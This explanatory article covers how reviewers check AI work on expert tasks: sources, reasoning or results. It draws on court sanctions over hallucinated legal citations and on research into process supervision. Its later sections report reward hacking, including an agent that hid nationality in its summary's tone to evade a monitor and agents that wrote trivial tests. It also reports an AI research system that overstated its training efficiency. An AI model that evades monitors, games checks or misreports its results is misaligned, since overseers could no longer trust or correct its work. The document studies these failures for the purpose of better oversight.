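# Checking an AI's sources versus checking its reasoning in oversight of expert tasks

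## What a reviewer of AI work can check

A person reviewing an artificial intelligence (AI) system's work on an expert task, such as a legal memo, a diagnosis or a research report, can check its sources, its reasoning and its final answer. A source check tests whether each cited source exists, whether the work quotes it correctly, and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. A reasoning check tests whether each step from the sources to the conclusion follows. A result check tests only whether the final answer is right. These checks catch different errors and require different amounts of time and knowledge.

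Choosing whether to check an AI's sources or its reasoning is part of a wider problem called scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues described it in 2016 as making good use of limited human supervision when training AI. Bowman and colleagues described it in 2022 as supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of what a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions and reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

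### How AI systems produce sourced answers

Most of these systems rest on a large language model, which Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes as a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and writes by repeating that prediction. On its own, the model can draw only on what it learned in training and the text it is given. Retrieval adds outside documents. Software searches a collection or the web and passes what it finds to the model along with the question. The answers can depend heavily on those documents. In one small test that Türkoğlu recounts, a system using a 2016 copy of Wikipedia correctly answered 70% of questions about the world leaders of 2016, but only 4% of those about the leaders of 2018.

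Many models also write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this a chain of thought and notes that it can make answers more accurate and give some indication of how the model reached them. A reviewer can read these steps, but Türkoğlu cautions that a readable explanation does not prove an answer correct. It is also disputed whether the written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

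### The source check

The easiest thing to check about a source is whether it exists, and software can do most of the checking. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, requested the web addresses that a group of AI systems had cited. When an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they concluded that a real page had gone offline; if it had no copy from any date, they counted the address as invented. Statutes allow an even simpler test. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for errors by legal AI agents, gives the example of an answer that relies on Article 1300 of a civil code with only 1,260 articles.

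The reviewer has to open the source to check a quotation. The words may differ from the original, or they may be accurate but appear on a different page from the one cited. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) treats a wrong page reference, which lawyers call an incorrect pincite, as a separate error from citing a nonexistent case.

Support is even harder to check, because a source can be real and on topic without backing the sentence that cites it. Such a citation is misgrounded. In another example from *LexAgentHallu*, an answer cites Article 1062 of the code as the rule on a married couple's joint debts, but the article concerns their joint property. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) argues that invented authorities and misattributed support pose different problems for whoever has to verify them. A database lookup exposes an invented case, but someone has to read the source to catch a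 misgrounded citation.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built an automated test that follows this order of difficulty. It checks whether the link works, then whether the page covers the same topic as the sentence, then whether the page supports the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. A citation fails the last check if the page contradicts the claim, omits it or leaves it uncertain.

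One document can contain all three kinds of citation error. Charlotin's database of court decisions on AI-generated falsehoods, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases under *Mata v. Avianca*. In that 2023 New York case, a federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm over a filing that relied on ChatGPT.

The border between support and reasoning is not sharp. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) discusses an answer that gives a 30-day deadline and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). The rule is real and concerns appeal deadlines, but its 30 days apply to ordinary civil cases. Other appeals have other deadlines, so the answer claims more than the rule supports. A reviewer who only looks for "30 days" in the text will find it and miss the problem. The paper also recommends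 that evaluators consider authority that the answer left out. That goes beyond a source check as defined above, because a reviewer needs some idea of what the argument required to notice that an authority is missing.

A source check also doesn't test whether the source is right, so an accurate quotation from a bad study passes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, found no benchmark that follows a claim all the way through its citation and the source passage to the reliability of the source.

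### The reasoning check and the result check

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that AI research systems record their work as a graph that connects sources to the claims in the finished report through inferences, each labeled by the system as deduction, induction or synthesis. Each pair of a claim and a source it cites is scored from 0 to 1 for how strongly the source entails the claim. One of their measures, provenance soundness, is the share of pairs that score above a set threshold. This measures the support part of a source check, but a report could have a perfect score and still combine two well-supported claims into a third that does not follow from them.

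They describe a failure of roughly this sort by the AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. The stated aim of one experiment was to reduce the computation needed to train a model without losing accuracy. Accuracy rose, but training took 23% more computation, and the system's paper still claimed improved training efficiency. A reader could confirm every measurement and miss the error, which was to infer greater efficiency from greater accuracy.

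For law, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, compiled a list of such errors by hand. They read 120 chains of reasoning, about 537 steps in all, that four language models had written in answer to questions on American civil procedure. Some errors were in the premises, where a model misread a rule or made up a fact. Others arose only at the conclusion, when a model reached a wrong conclusion from true but incomplete premises, or the right conclusion from false ones. Mishra and colleagues argue that a wrong conclusion from wholly correct premises is a case of incomplete premises, because something the argument needed was left out. A reviewer checking reasoning therefore also has to look for missing premises, which is harder than checking the stated ones.

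When somebody already has the answer, a reviewer can check the result without all this reading. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used school arithmetic problems whose answers are whole numbers, so a program could mark them by comparing numbers. They also had people look for wrong steps in solutions that ended in the right number, because wrong answers are easy to filter out, while faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer is much harder to catch.

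### Process-based and outcome-based oversight

Process-based oversight judges or trains an AI on how it reached an answer, while outcome-based oversight considers only whether the final answer is right or works. Uesato and colleagues drew this distinction for training, where feedback can be given on each step or only on the end result. Ought (2022), which built the research assistant Elicit, sees a spectrum between the two, with most practical systems somewhere in the middle. Its example of trust in a process is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no record of earlier copies to go by, but they expected the telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

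A result check is outcome-based. Source checks and reasoning checks are both process-based, but a source check examines only the inputs of the process. In another of Ought's examples, someone wants to know whether iron supplements will help them. They make the question precise, search for studies, and check whether each study had participants similar to them, whether it was a randomised trial, and how great its risk of bias is. They discard the studies that fail and combine the rest into an answer. If an AI did this, a source check of its review would confirm that the studies exist and found what the review says they found. The reviewer would still not know whether the search had missed the best trial, whether the participants were comparable, or whether the summary follows from the remaining studies.

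### What makes a task an expert task

For oversight, an expert task is one that the reviewer often cannot redo and whose result may come late or never. School arithmetic meets neither condition. A computer program with a thorough set of tests may meet only the first, because writing it may be far beyond the reviewer's skill but the tests give a result within minutes.

Reviewers may lack the knowledge to redo the work, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes it a basic requirement that oversight remain reliable even if the overseer could not reproduce the reasoning. More often, reviewers lack the time. A senior lawyer could redo the research for a junior's memo, but then there would have been little point in asking for the memo. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) therefore treats the problem as one of efficiency, and Rasheed and colleagues require that verifying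 AI research take far less effort than producing it. The AI Scientist's paper on training efficiency did not meet that condition. Independent evaluators spent hours going through code and logs to find out what had gone wrong, and this took close to as much effort as doing the research themselves.

The results of some work come late or never. Ought says gathering outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" for forecasts over several decades, government policy, and the plans of people and institutions. Much legal advice is similar, because a court may not rule on the point until years later, or at all if the parties settle.

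### An example: the limitation memo

Suppose that a homeowner sues her builder over a defect in her house, and her lawyer asks an AI system whether she sued in time. (The case and the statute are invented.) She filed the claim on 2 April 2026. The memo that comes back argues as follows:

1. The statute allows three years from the day when the owner "knew or ought to have known" of the defect. The memo cites the statute.
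2. The owner saw cracks in a wall in 2021. The memo cites an inspection report, which records that she told the inspector so.
3. The inspection report, which she received on 10 May 2023, identified the defect. The memo cites the report again.
4. The three years therefore ran from 10 May 2023 to 10 May 2026.
5. The claim is in time, with 38 days to spare, and the owner should refuse the builder's offer to settle.

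A source check finds nothing wrong. The statute and the report exist, the quotation is exact, and each source supports the sentence that cites it. Line 4 has no citation, but that alone doesn't suggest an error, since inferences often have none.

A reasoning check finds a gap between lines 3 and 4. The report shows that the owner *knew* of the defect by 10 May 2023. But the statute also starts the limitation period when she *ought to have known*, which might have been two years earlier, when she saw the cracks described in line 2. Counting from the report assumes that seeing the cracks did not start the period, and the memo contains no argument for this. If it did, the period ended in 2024 and the claim is about two years late. The memo's conclusion could still be right, because many walls have harmless cracks and a court might well agree that she had no reason to suspect a defect. The check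 shows the reviewer which question is unanswered, and the reviewer then has to answer it or send the memo back.

A result check has to wait until a court rules on whether the claim was in time. By then the owner will already have accepted or refused the builder's offer. If the court rules against her, the lawyer learns that the memo was wrong but can't tell where from the result alone. If the court rules in her favour, the memo passes the check despite its gap, which is what Mishra and colleagues call a right conclusion from incomplete premises. The lawyer could get an earlier answer by asking a colleague to research the question independently and comparing the colleague's conclusion with the memo's, but that means doing the work twice.

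### Four kinds of question in one memo

The memo's answer depends on four questions, and appellate courts would not review them all in the same way.

In the statute, "the defect" might refer to damage that an owner can see or to the underlying fault that causes it. The answer is the same for every homeowner and depends on the wording and on earlier decisions, which a reviewer with legal training can read too.

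When the owner saw the cracks is a question about a past event, and the evidence might be photographs, messages or her own testimony. A source check is most useful here, because the reviewer mainly needs to know whether the record supports the statement. The exact date matters little. The claim is late if the time limit started running on any day before 2 April 2023, so the owner's memory would have to be wrong by more than a year to change the result.

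The memo's missing step concerns whether seeing the cracks meant that she ought to have known of the defect. Two lawyers who agree on what the statute means and on when she saw the cracks can still disagree about this, since it depends on how wide the cracks were, whether they grew, and what an ordinary owner would have made of them. *LexAgentHallu* also separates applying a rule badly from getting the rule wrong, sorting errors in legal content by source, rule, procedure and application. No source states the answer for this owner and this wall, and earlier cases can only offer comparisons.

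Whether she should settle depends partly on her chance of winning. Suppose the claim is worth 200,000 and the builder offers 120,000. If she is certain to win, she should refuse. If there is an even chance that the court finds her claim late, and she would otherwise win, then going to trial is worth 100,000 on average, before costs, and the offer looks good. So the advice on settling also depends on the unargued step about the cracks. But an owner who cannot afford to lose might reasonably accept much less than 100,000. The eventual result is a poor test of the advice, because she could refuse the offer on the strength of the memo and win the full amount even if the advice was bad.

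## The case for checking the sources

The limitation memo would pass a source check because its gap is in a step that cites nothing. Several American courts nonetheless have rules that make a source check the required review. The check has practical advantages. It usually has a definite answer, which a person who could not have written the document can often find, and software can do part of the work. If nobody does the check, a court can establish who should have done it.

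### Checking one citation

In January 2026 a lawyer in a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery filed a brief that he had revised with an AI tool. The opposing lawyers told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law, and he filed a correction the next day. But Vice Chancellor Will (2026) found in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that he had kept the false statements and deleted only the quotation marks around them.

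The corrected brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a 2002 decision, for the principle that fiduciaries (people who manage something on behalf of others) "almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve". The case exists, and the brief doesn't claim to quote it here, so there is no quotation to check. But *Perconti* concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain the principle, so it doesn't support the sentence that cites it. The lawyer had assured the court that his authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". Anyone with a copy of *Perconti* could find that it didn't support his argument.

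A source check usually has a definite answer. Two lawyers who read *Perconti* are unlikely to disagree about whether the principle is in it, but they could easily disagree about the flaws in the limitation memo. Whether a source supports a claim is sometimes borderline, as with the appeal deadline that applies to only some appeals, but the reviewer still only has to compare one sentence with one text rather than work through the whole argument.

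Checking the sources first also makes sense. If a premise is invented, even valid steps that rest on it establish nothing, and the reviewer can send the work back without studying those steps.

### What software can do

Software can check whether sources exist on a scale no group of people could match. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that AI had invented 146,932 citations from 2025 alone. Journals and preprint moderators had caught only a fraction of them. Charlotin has used his database of court decisions to develop PelAIkan, an automated reference checker for legal documents.

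Support is harder to check automatically. The usual approach is to ask whether the source passage entails the sentence, meaning that a reader who accepts the passage must accept the sentence too. Software splits the document into sentences and pairs each one with the passage it cites. If the citation gives no page, the software must first find the relevant passage, and a wrong choice can make a good citation look bad. A language model then scores each pair, much as in the scheme of Rasheed and colleagues, and every pair below a chosen threshold goes to a person. Raising the threshold catches more unsupported sentences but makes the person spend more time on good citations.

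In the limitation memo, the statute's phrase "knew or ought to have known" entails the sentence "The period can start before the owner actually knows of the defect", although the two share few words. It does not entail "The period starts when the owner receives an inspection report", because the statute has no such condition.

Two measures summarize the results for a whole document:

- Citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations
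- Citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support ÷ all sentences that need a citation

Suppose a report has ten sentences that need a citation. Eight have one citation each and two have none. Six of the eight citations support their sentences. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. If the AI system deletes the two bad citations, precision rises to 100% but recall stays at 60%, because four sentences still lack support. If it instead keeps them and finds good sources for the two uncited sentences, both measures are 8/10, or 80%. An evaluator who looked only at precision would prefer the system that deleted citations.

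When a sentence has several citations, each may support only part of it. If it states that a drug lowers blood pressure and causes headaches, one trial may support the first claim and another the second. A common solution is to measure recall by checking whether the cited passages together support the sentence. For precision, a citation counts as good if it supports the sentence by itself or if removing it would leave the sentence unsupported.

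Someone also has to decide which sentences need a citation. The limitation memo has three citations, all good, so its precision is 100%. Its recall is also 100% if only the first three lines need a citation, but 60% if the deadline calculation and the final advice do too. Evaluators usually don't expect a source for an inference, so the memo would probably score 100% on both.

### Who does the check and who answers for it

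Checking a source only requires comparing a sentence with a text, so a senior lawyer can give the work to someone junior. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer in *Leiske* asked a junior attorney and a paralegal to check the citations, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. But under the court's Rule 11, whoever signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law warrants its legal contentions. Will held that a lawyer can't delegate this duty and wrote that relying on a paralegal does not discharge it, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

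Her order also shows how much a court can learn afterwards about a source check. She told the lawyer to state in an affidavit who had entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, which databases they had used, whether any attorney had read the cited text, and whether the paralegal's edits had reached the final brief. These questions have factual answers. A court would find it much harder to establish whether somebody had thought carefully enough about an inference.

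In November 2026 Will ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. Brinsa reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm avoided joint responsibility because its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and more than 200 of its employees had completed training in AI ethics.

The lawyer's clients won the fee dispute anyway. In *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, Charlotin told AFP that some other lawyers with hallucinated citations have also won because they were right on the merits. Someone who checked only the result would approve such a brief. Courts still object to it because judges and opposing lawyers have to rely on a filing's account of the law.

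### Court rules and sanctions

American lawyers had a duty to verify their citations long before AI tools existed. In Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough*, a critic of mandatory AI labels points out that the court in *Mata v. Avianca* needed only the existing federal Rule 11 to punish the lawyers. Courts now see less excuse for not checking.

For example, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit decided *Dec v. Mullin* on 30 March 2026. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports that a lawyer's brief cited two nonexistent cases and contained a false quotation. The errors were in the section on the standard of review, which determines how far an appellate court defers to the decision it reviews. The lawyer denied using AI and later explained that she had copied the cases from another brief, which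 could not be found. *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief* (Bott, 2026) reports that the court found her denial plausible and only admonished her.

The judges faulted her for not checking. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) includes their reminder to lawyers that checking is "easier now than ever", because they can submit an entire brief to Westlaw or LexisNexis, the main legal databases. On this view, it hardly matters whether a person or a machine invented the case. Ancel Glink's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the same court did sanction a lawyer over AI hallucinations in a later immigration appeal.

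Florida turned this expectation into a statewide rule. Under *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (Supreme Court of Florida, 2026), anyone who signs a court filing also states that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The requirement took effect on 15 June 2026 and applies to lawyers and people who represent themselves, whether or not they used AI. Judges may respond to a false statement with a reprimand, contempt, costs or attorneys' fees, and may strike the document or dismiss the case.

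The Florida court also barred local courts from requiring people to disclose their use of AI or to make separate certifications about it. Several local courts had imposed such requirements, so filers faced different rules in different courts. By contrast, Yeary (2026) reports that the federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires filers to disclose on the first page of a brief that it was prepared with generative AI. Disclosure may prompt a judge to look harder, but it doesn't show that anybody has opened the sources.

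A lawyer cited seven nonexistent cases in the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, without looking them up (Colorado Politics, 2026). She had asked ChatGPT for a Tenth Circuit decision to support an argument, and it produced a plausible case name with an invented argument. On 20 November 2026, the court posted a rule on filings that use AI. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027, the court can respond to a violation by treating the affected issue as waived, striking the document, or affirming or dismissing the appeal. It can also impose a fine or make the offender pay some of the other side's attorney fees.

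Connecticut's state judges have a broader requirement. According to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, filers must independently verify AI-produced evidence as well as citations and legal authorities, and a violation can end their case.

### The fall in reported cases

Invented citations may be getting less common. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Charlotin does not consider this a large number. He had logged 462 cases from the first quarter of the year, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. He attributes the drop largely to better AI models and tools, and Henderson reports that he also credits greater awareness of hallucinations.

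The new court rules can explain little of this decline, because it began before Florida's rule took effect and the Tenth Circuit's rule does not apply yet.

The size of the fall is also uncertain. Charlotin mainly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. His count therefore omits false citations that nobody noticed, and a decision can come months after the filing. He also keeps finding older cases. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put his total at 712. His latest total includes 1,390 cases from 2026 and 944 from earlier years, so he appears to have added more than 200 of the earlier cases since then. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. Even on the current figures, there are more cases from 2026 than from all earlier years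 combined.

The British numbers do not show a fall. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) listed 76 confirmed or suspected cases by 3 September. Eight weeks later, Lee published *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

The kind of error may also be changing. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) quotes the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which said in February that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. If so, looking up case names will catch a shrinking share of the errors, and reviewers will have to read the sources more often, which is slower.

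### *Williams v. Honl*

In *Williams v. Honl*, an April opinion by Chief Judge Lagesen (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals found errors of this kind in a brief. The brief cited six of its nine cases for quotations that did not exist or for propositions "not plausibly attributable to them". If each case counts as one citation, the brief's citation precision was at most 3/9, or 33%. The six cases exist, so a search for their names would not have exposed the errors.

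An appendix to the opinion lists the problems case by case. The appeal involved Oregon's anti-SLAPP law, which allows early dismissal of some lawsuits over speech on public issues. The brief quoted *Tubra v. Cooke* on how an employer's claim had survived a motion under that law, but the quotation did not exist and *Tubra* had not involved such a motion. The brief cited *Neumann v. Liles* for de novo review, in which the appellate court decides the question afresh, but the opposing lawyer pointed out that the cited decision did not discuss standards of review. The brief also quoted *Staten v. Steel* as holding that "private, employment-related disputes" are not matters of public interest, but according to the opposing lawyer, *Staten* did not involve employment.

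After reading these objections, the lawyer who had filed the brief asked to replace it. In her motion, she said the new version corrected the legal standard and citations, but she did not mention AI. The proposed replacement dropped four of the seven cases in the appendix. It kept *Staten* but removed the quotation and cited the case for a broad distinction between public and private matters, a change that resembles the correction in *Leiske*. The court refused the replacement and struck the original. The lawyer then acknowledged that she had used AI for research and drafting without checking the quotations and propositions against the cases.

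The court ordered the lawyer's side to pay $8,044.25 for about 23 hours of work by the opposing lawyer and her assistant. Most of that time went into the answering brief, which they would have had to write anyway. But the opposing lawyer said the errors had added to the work, because she had to search for nonexistent quotations and reread cases for propositions that were not there. A reviewer can confirm a real quotation by finding it once, but has to go through the whole opinion to be sure that one is missing. Checking a source therefore takes the least work for the person who adds the citation, who can record the exact passage at the time. This is a good reason to make whoever files the document responsible for the check.

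Lagesen did not think this duty was enough. She wrote that generating a brief with AI and then only cite-checking it "bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law". She agreed that cite-checking is important, but observed that it is "not the type of work that requires a law degree". Lawyers acquire and keep their expertise by reading, writing and talking about the law, and in her view those who let AI do this risk losing their claim to the title. A source check is easy to delegate because it requires little expertise, and she refuses to treat it as a lawyer's review for the same reason.

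Her remark goes further than the case required. Nobody had checked this brief before filing it, and a competent source check would have caught the false quotations and propositions. *Williams* therefore shows what happens without a source check, but it is not an example of a brief that passed one and was still badly argued.

The court allowed a new brief, but if the same lawyer filed it, she would have to certify that she had drafted it herself without generative AI, read every source it cited, and verified that each source exists. She could still use Westlaw and Lexis for research and a word processor's ordinary spelling and grammar functions. The certification required more reading than most cite-checks do, but it did not require her to attest that the argument was sound. The court tried to ensure sound reasoning by requiring that a lawyer, not an AI, write the brief.

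### The source check as a minimum

A defender of the source check can accept most of what Lagesen wrote. Courts require the check as a minimum, which can be worth enforcing even though passing it proves little. EDRM's *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (2026) contrasts *Williams* with *Dec*, but the two decisions are compatible. The Seventh Circuit faulted a lawyer for skipping an easy check, and the Oregon court warned lawyers not to rely on that check alone.

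Florida's rule has the same structure. Its signers also represent that there are "good grounds to support the document", which covers the argument, but only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief". The new line about authorities has no such qualification. The difference is reasonable if a signer can find out for certain whether a case exists but can only form an opinion on whether an argument is good.

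Some judges have asked for more than a check of sources. A standing order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, requires filers to certify that a human has reviewed all AI-drafted language for accuracy. The Fifth Circuit proposed a certificate that would have covered "all citations and legal analysis", according to the text reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. It abandoned the plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were sufficient, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). InternetUA also reports that the Tenth Circuit's draft of September 2026 covered legal analysis, but Henderson's account of the final rule mentions only authorities and quotations.

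A certificate that a human reviewed the analysis would be difficult to enforce. A judge can show that a certificate about sources is false by looking for a cited case and not finding it. But a bad argument does not prove that no human reviewed it, because people approve bad arguments too.

The reply that checking sources is only a minimum duty has a weakness, because it depends on someone doing the rest of the review. The homeowner's lawyer could truthfully represent that every authority in the limitation memo exists and is accurately cited. The question of whether the cracks had already started the three-year limitation period would fall under "good grounds", for which Florida's rule requires only the lawyer's honest belief.

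## The case for checking the reasoning

In *Williams*, the Oregon court tried to ensure a sound argument by deciding who could write it. Supporters of reasoning checks want someone to test each step of the argument, which is how the homeowner's lawyer would find the gap in the limitation memo. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun gave an early statement of this view in AI research in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay for Ought. They argue mainly against relying on results, which may arrive too late and an AI system can learn to fake.

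### When results are late or misleading

AI developers can quickly collect results for some tasks, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation, but not for others, such as predicting a vaccine's effects over several decades. Ought therefore expects AI to surpass people sooner at persuasion than at long-term planning or policy. It proposes dividing a long task into short parts that make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate or judge each part. For example, an AI business adviser could learn either from a company's eventual profits or from decisions that looked good in advance to a supervisor with AI tools for evaluating them.

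The essay's second argument is about safety. Developers who can't measure what they want have to reward a substitute, such as whether things seem to be going well. It might then be easier for a capable system to compromise the sensors, or corrupt the institutions that do the measuring, than to do the work.

Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training on results has usually worked better. Researchers in computer vision and language processing began with systems whose parts had clear roles, then replaced them with systems trained as a whole, which performed much better. One reader of Ought's essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, doubted that companies would resist the pressure to do the same elsewhere. The reader thought systems with understandable parts would survive only if they were cheaper, for instance because many robots could share one vision component.

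Psychologists have compared the two approaches in people. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, found that people judged better when they expected to justify their procedure than when they expected an assessment of their results. But Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, found that forecasters accountable for results were more accurate than those accountable for their process. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament, and the gap in accuracy grew over time. Forecasters accountable for their process shared more useful knowledge with others. The tournament's questions had answers within months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes, whereas Ought's argument is about tasks where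 people can't.

### Rewarding any method that scores well

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by giving its behaviour a numerical reward and making highly rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward depends only on results, training strengthens any method that scores well, including methods the developer would not approve of. Researchers call using such methods reward hacking, and it is especially hard to detect when it takes several steps that each look harmless.

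Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for this problem. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

rᵢ + aᵢ

where aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer still looks ahead, but the agent has no incentive to set up a trick in one step that pays off in another.

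In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized mentions of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The agent trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

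Another agent had to write tests for a program and then write the program. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests, which bad programs could pass. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but performed better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In these experiments, the ordinary and MONA agents received the same rewards at each step. Step-by-step feedback alone therefore didn't prevent the tricks, because ordinary training also credited the first step with the success of the second. The loan trick came back even under MONA when a summary's approval depended on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it. MONA needs an overseer who judges in advance whether a step makes sense.

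MONA doesn't stop reward hacking within a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. It also gives up good strategies that no overseer would have approved in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of that time, because they considered their risks limited.

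### How to score steps

Researchers have turned the reasoning check into an algorithm called process supervision. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, set the pattern for much of the later work:

1. A program splits a solution into steps, usually at line breaks.
2. People or software label each step right or wrong, often stopping at the first error.
3. A language model learns from these labels to predict the probability p that a step is right, given the question and the steps so far. This is the process reward model. Its training penalty is −log p for a right step and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one, so a confident mistake is costly.
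4. A formula combines the step scores into one score for the solution, usually by multiplying them or taking the lowest.
5. Developers use the scores to pick the best of many solutions, or as rewards for training the model that writes them.

Suppose a process reward model gives the five lines of the limitation memo scores of 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.40 and 0.90. The product is 0.34 and the lowest score is 0.40. Either number is a warning, and the individual scores point the reviewer to line 4. An outcome reward model instead learns from one label per solution and gives the memo a single score. A low score would show that the memo is probably wrong but not where the error is.

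Multiplying the scores penalizes long solutions. Twenty steps at 0.98 each multiply to 0.67, while five steps at 0.93 multiply to 0.70, so the shorter solution ranks higher even though each of its steps scores lower. Taking the lowest score instead ranks the longer one higher. In practice, Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the methods.

### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues trained one version of a language model to imitate people's solutions to arithmetic problems, and another on the model's own solutions that reached the right answer. The two versions gave wrong final answers about equally often (22.3% for the first and 23.5% for the second). But when raters read solutions with right answers, they found a wrong step in 11.4% of the first version's solutions and 19.8% of the second's. These rates are uncertain because raters often disagreed. They fall to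 4.8% and 7.9% if we count only errors that both raters found, and rise to 18.0% and 31.7% if we count errors that either rater found.

In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and gave the right answer, 12.

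Uesato and colleagues also found that labels on final answers could teach a model something about steps. They trained an outcome reward model on final-answer labels, and its scores agreed with those labels 77% of the time but with people's labels for steps 85% of the time. When they used its scores as the training signal instead of the final answers, the share of right answers with a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may not carry over to other subjects, because in arithmetic a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so final answers contain a lot of information about the steps.

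Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems, from the MATH benchmark, and about 800,000 labeled steps, compared with about 10,000 for Uesato and colleagues. The steps came from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labelers knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution. Most of the solutions they saw had wrong answers but high scores from the current process reward model, which meant the model had scored at least one step incorrectly.

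For the test, a version of GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems that were not in the training set. The process reward model picked one solution per problem, and 78.2% of those it picked had the right answer. Lightman and colleagues also tried 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions per question. The process reward model picked a right answer for 72.9% of these questions, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

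The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, which could have explained the gap. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions and changed only the labels, which their large process reward model supplied in place of human labelers. Step labels still gave better results. The researchers' explanation is that when a long solution is labeled only as wrong, the model has to infer where the mistake was. Most solutions to difficult problems contain a mistake somewhere, so that label provides very little information.

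### Step labels from final answers

By 2026 researchers often generated step labels automatically. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common method. Software gives a model the solution up to a given step, and the model finishes it many times. The step's label is the share of attempts that reach the known answer. If six of eight succeed, the label is 0.75. The label can therefore be high for a wrong step that the model tends to recover from, or low for a correct step when the remaining work is hard.

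This method saves labor, but it weakens Ought's case. It needs a known final answer, so it doesn't work on questions whose results never become known. It also makes approval of a step depend on what follows, which Farquhar and colleagues warn against.

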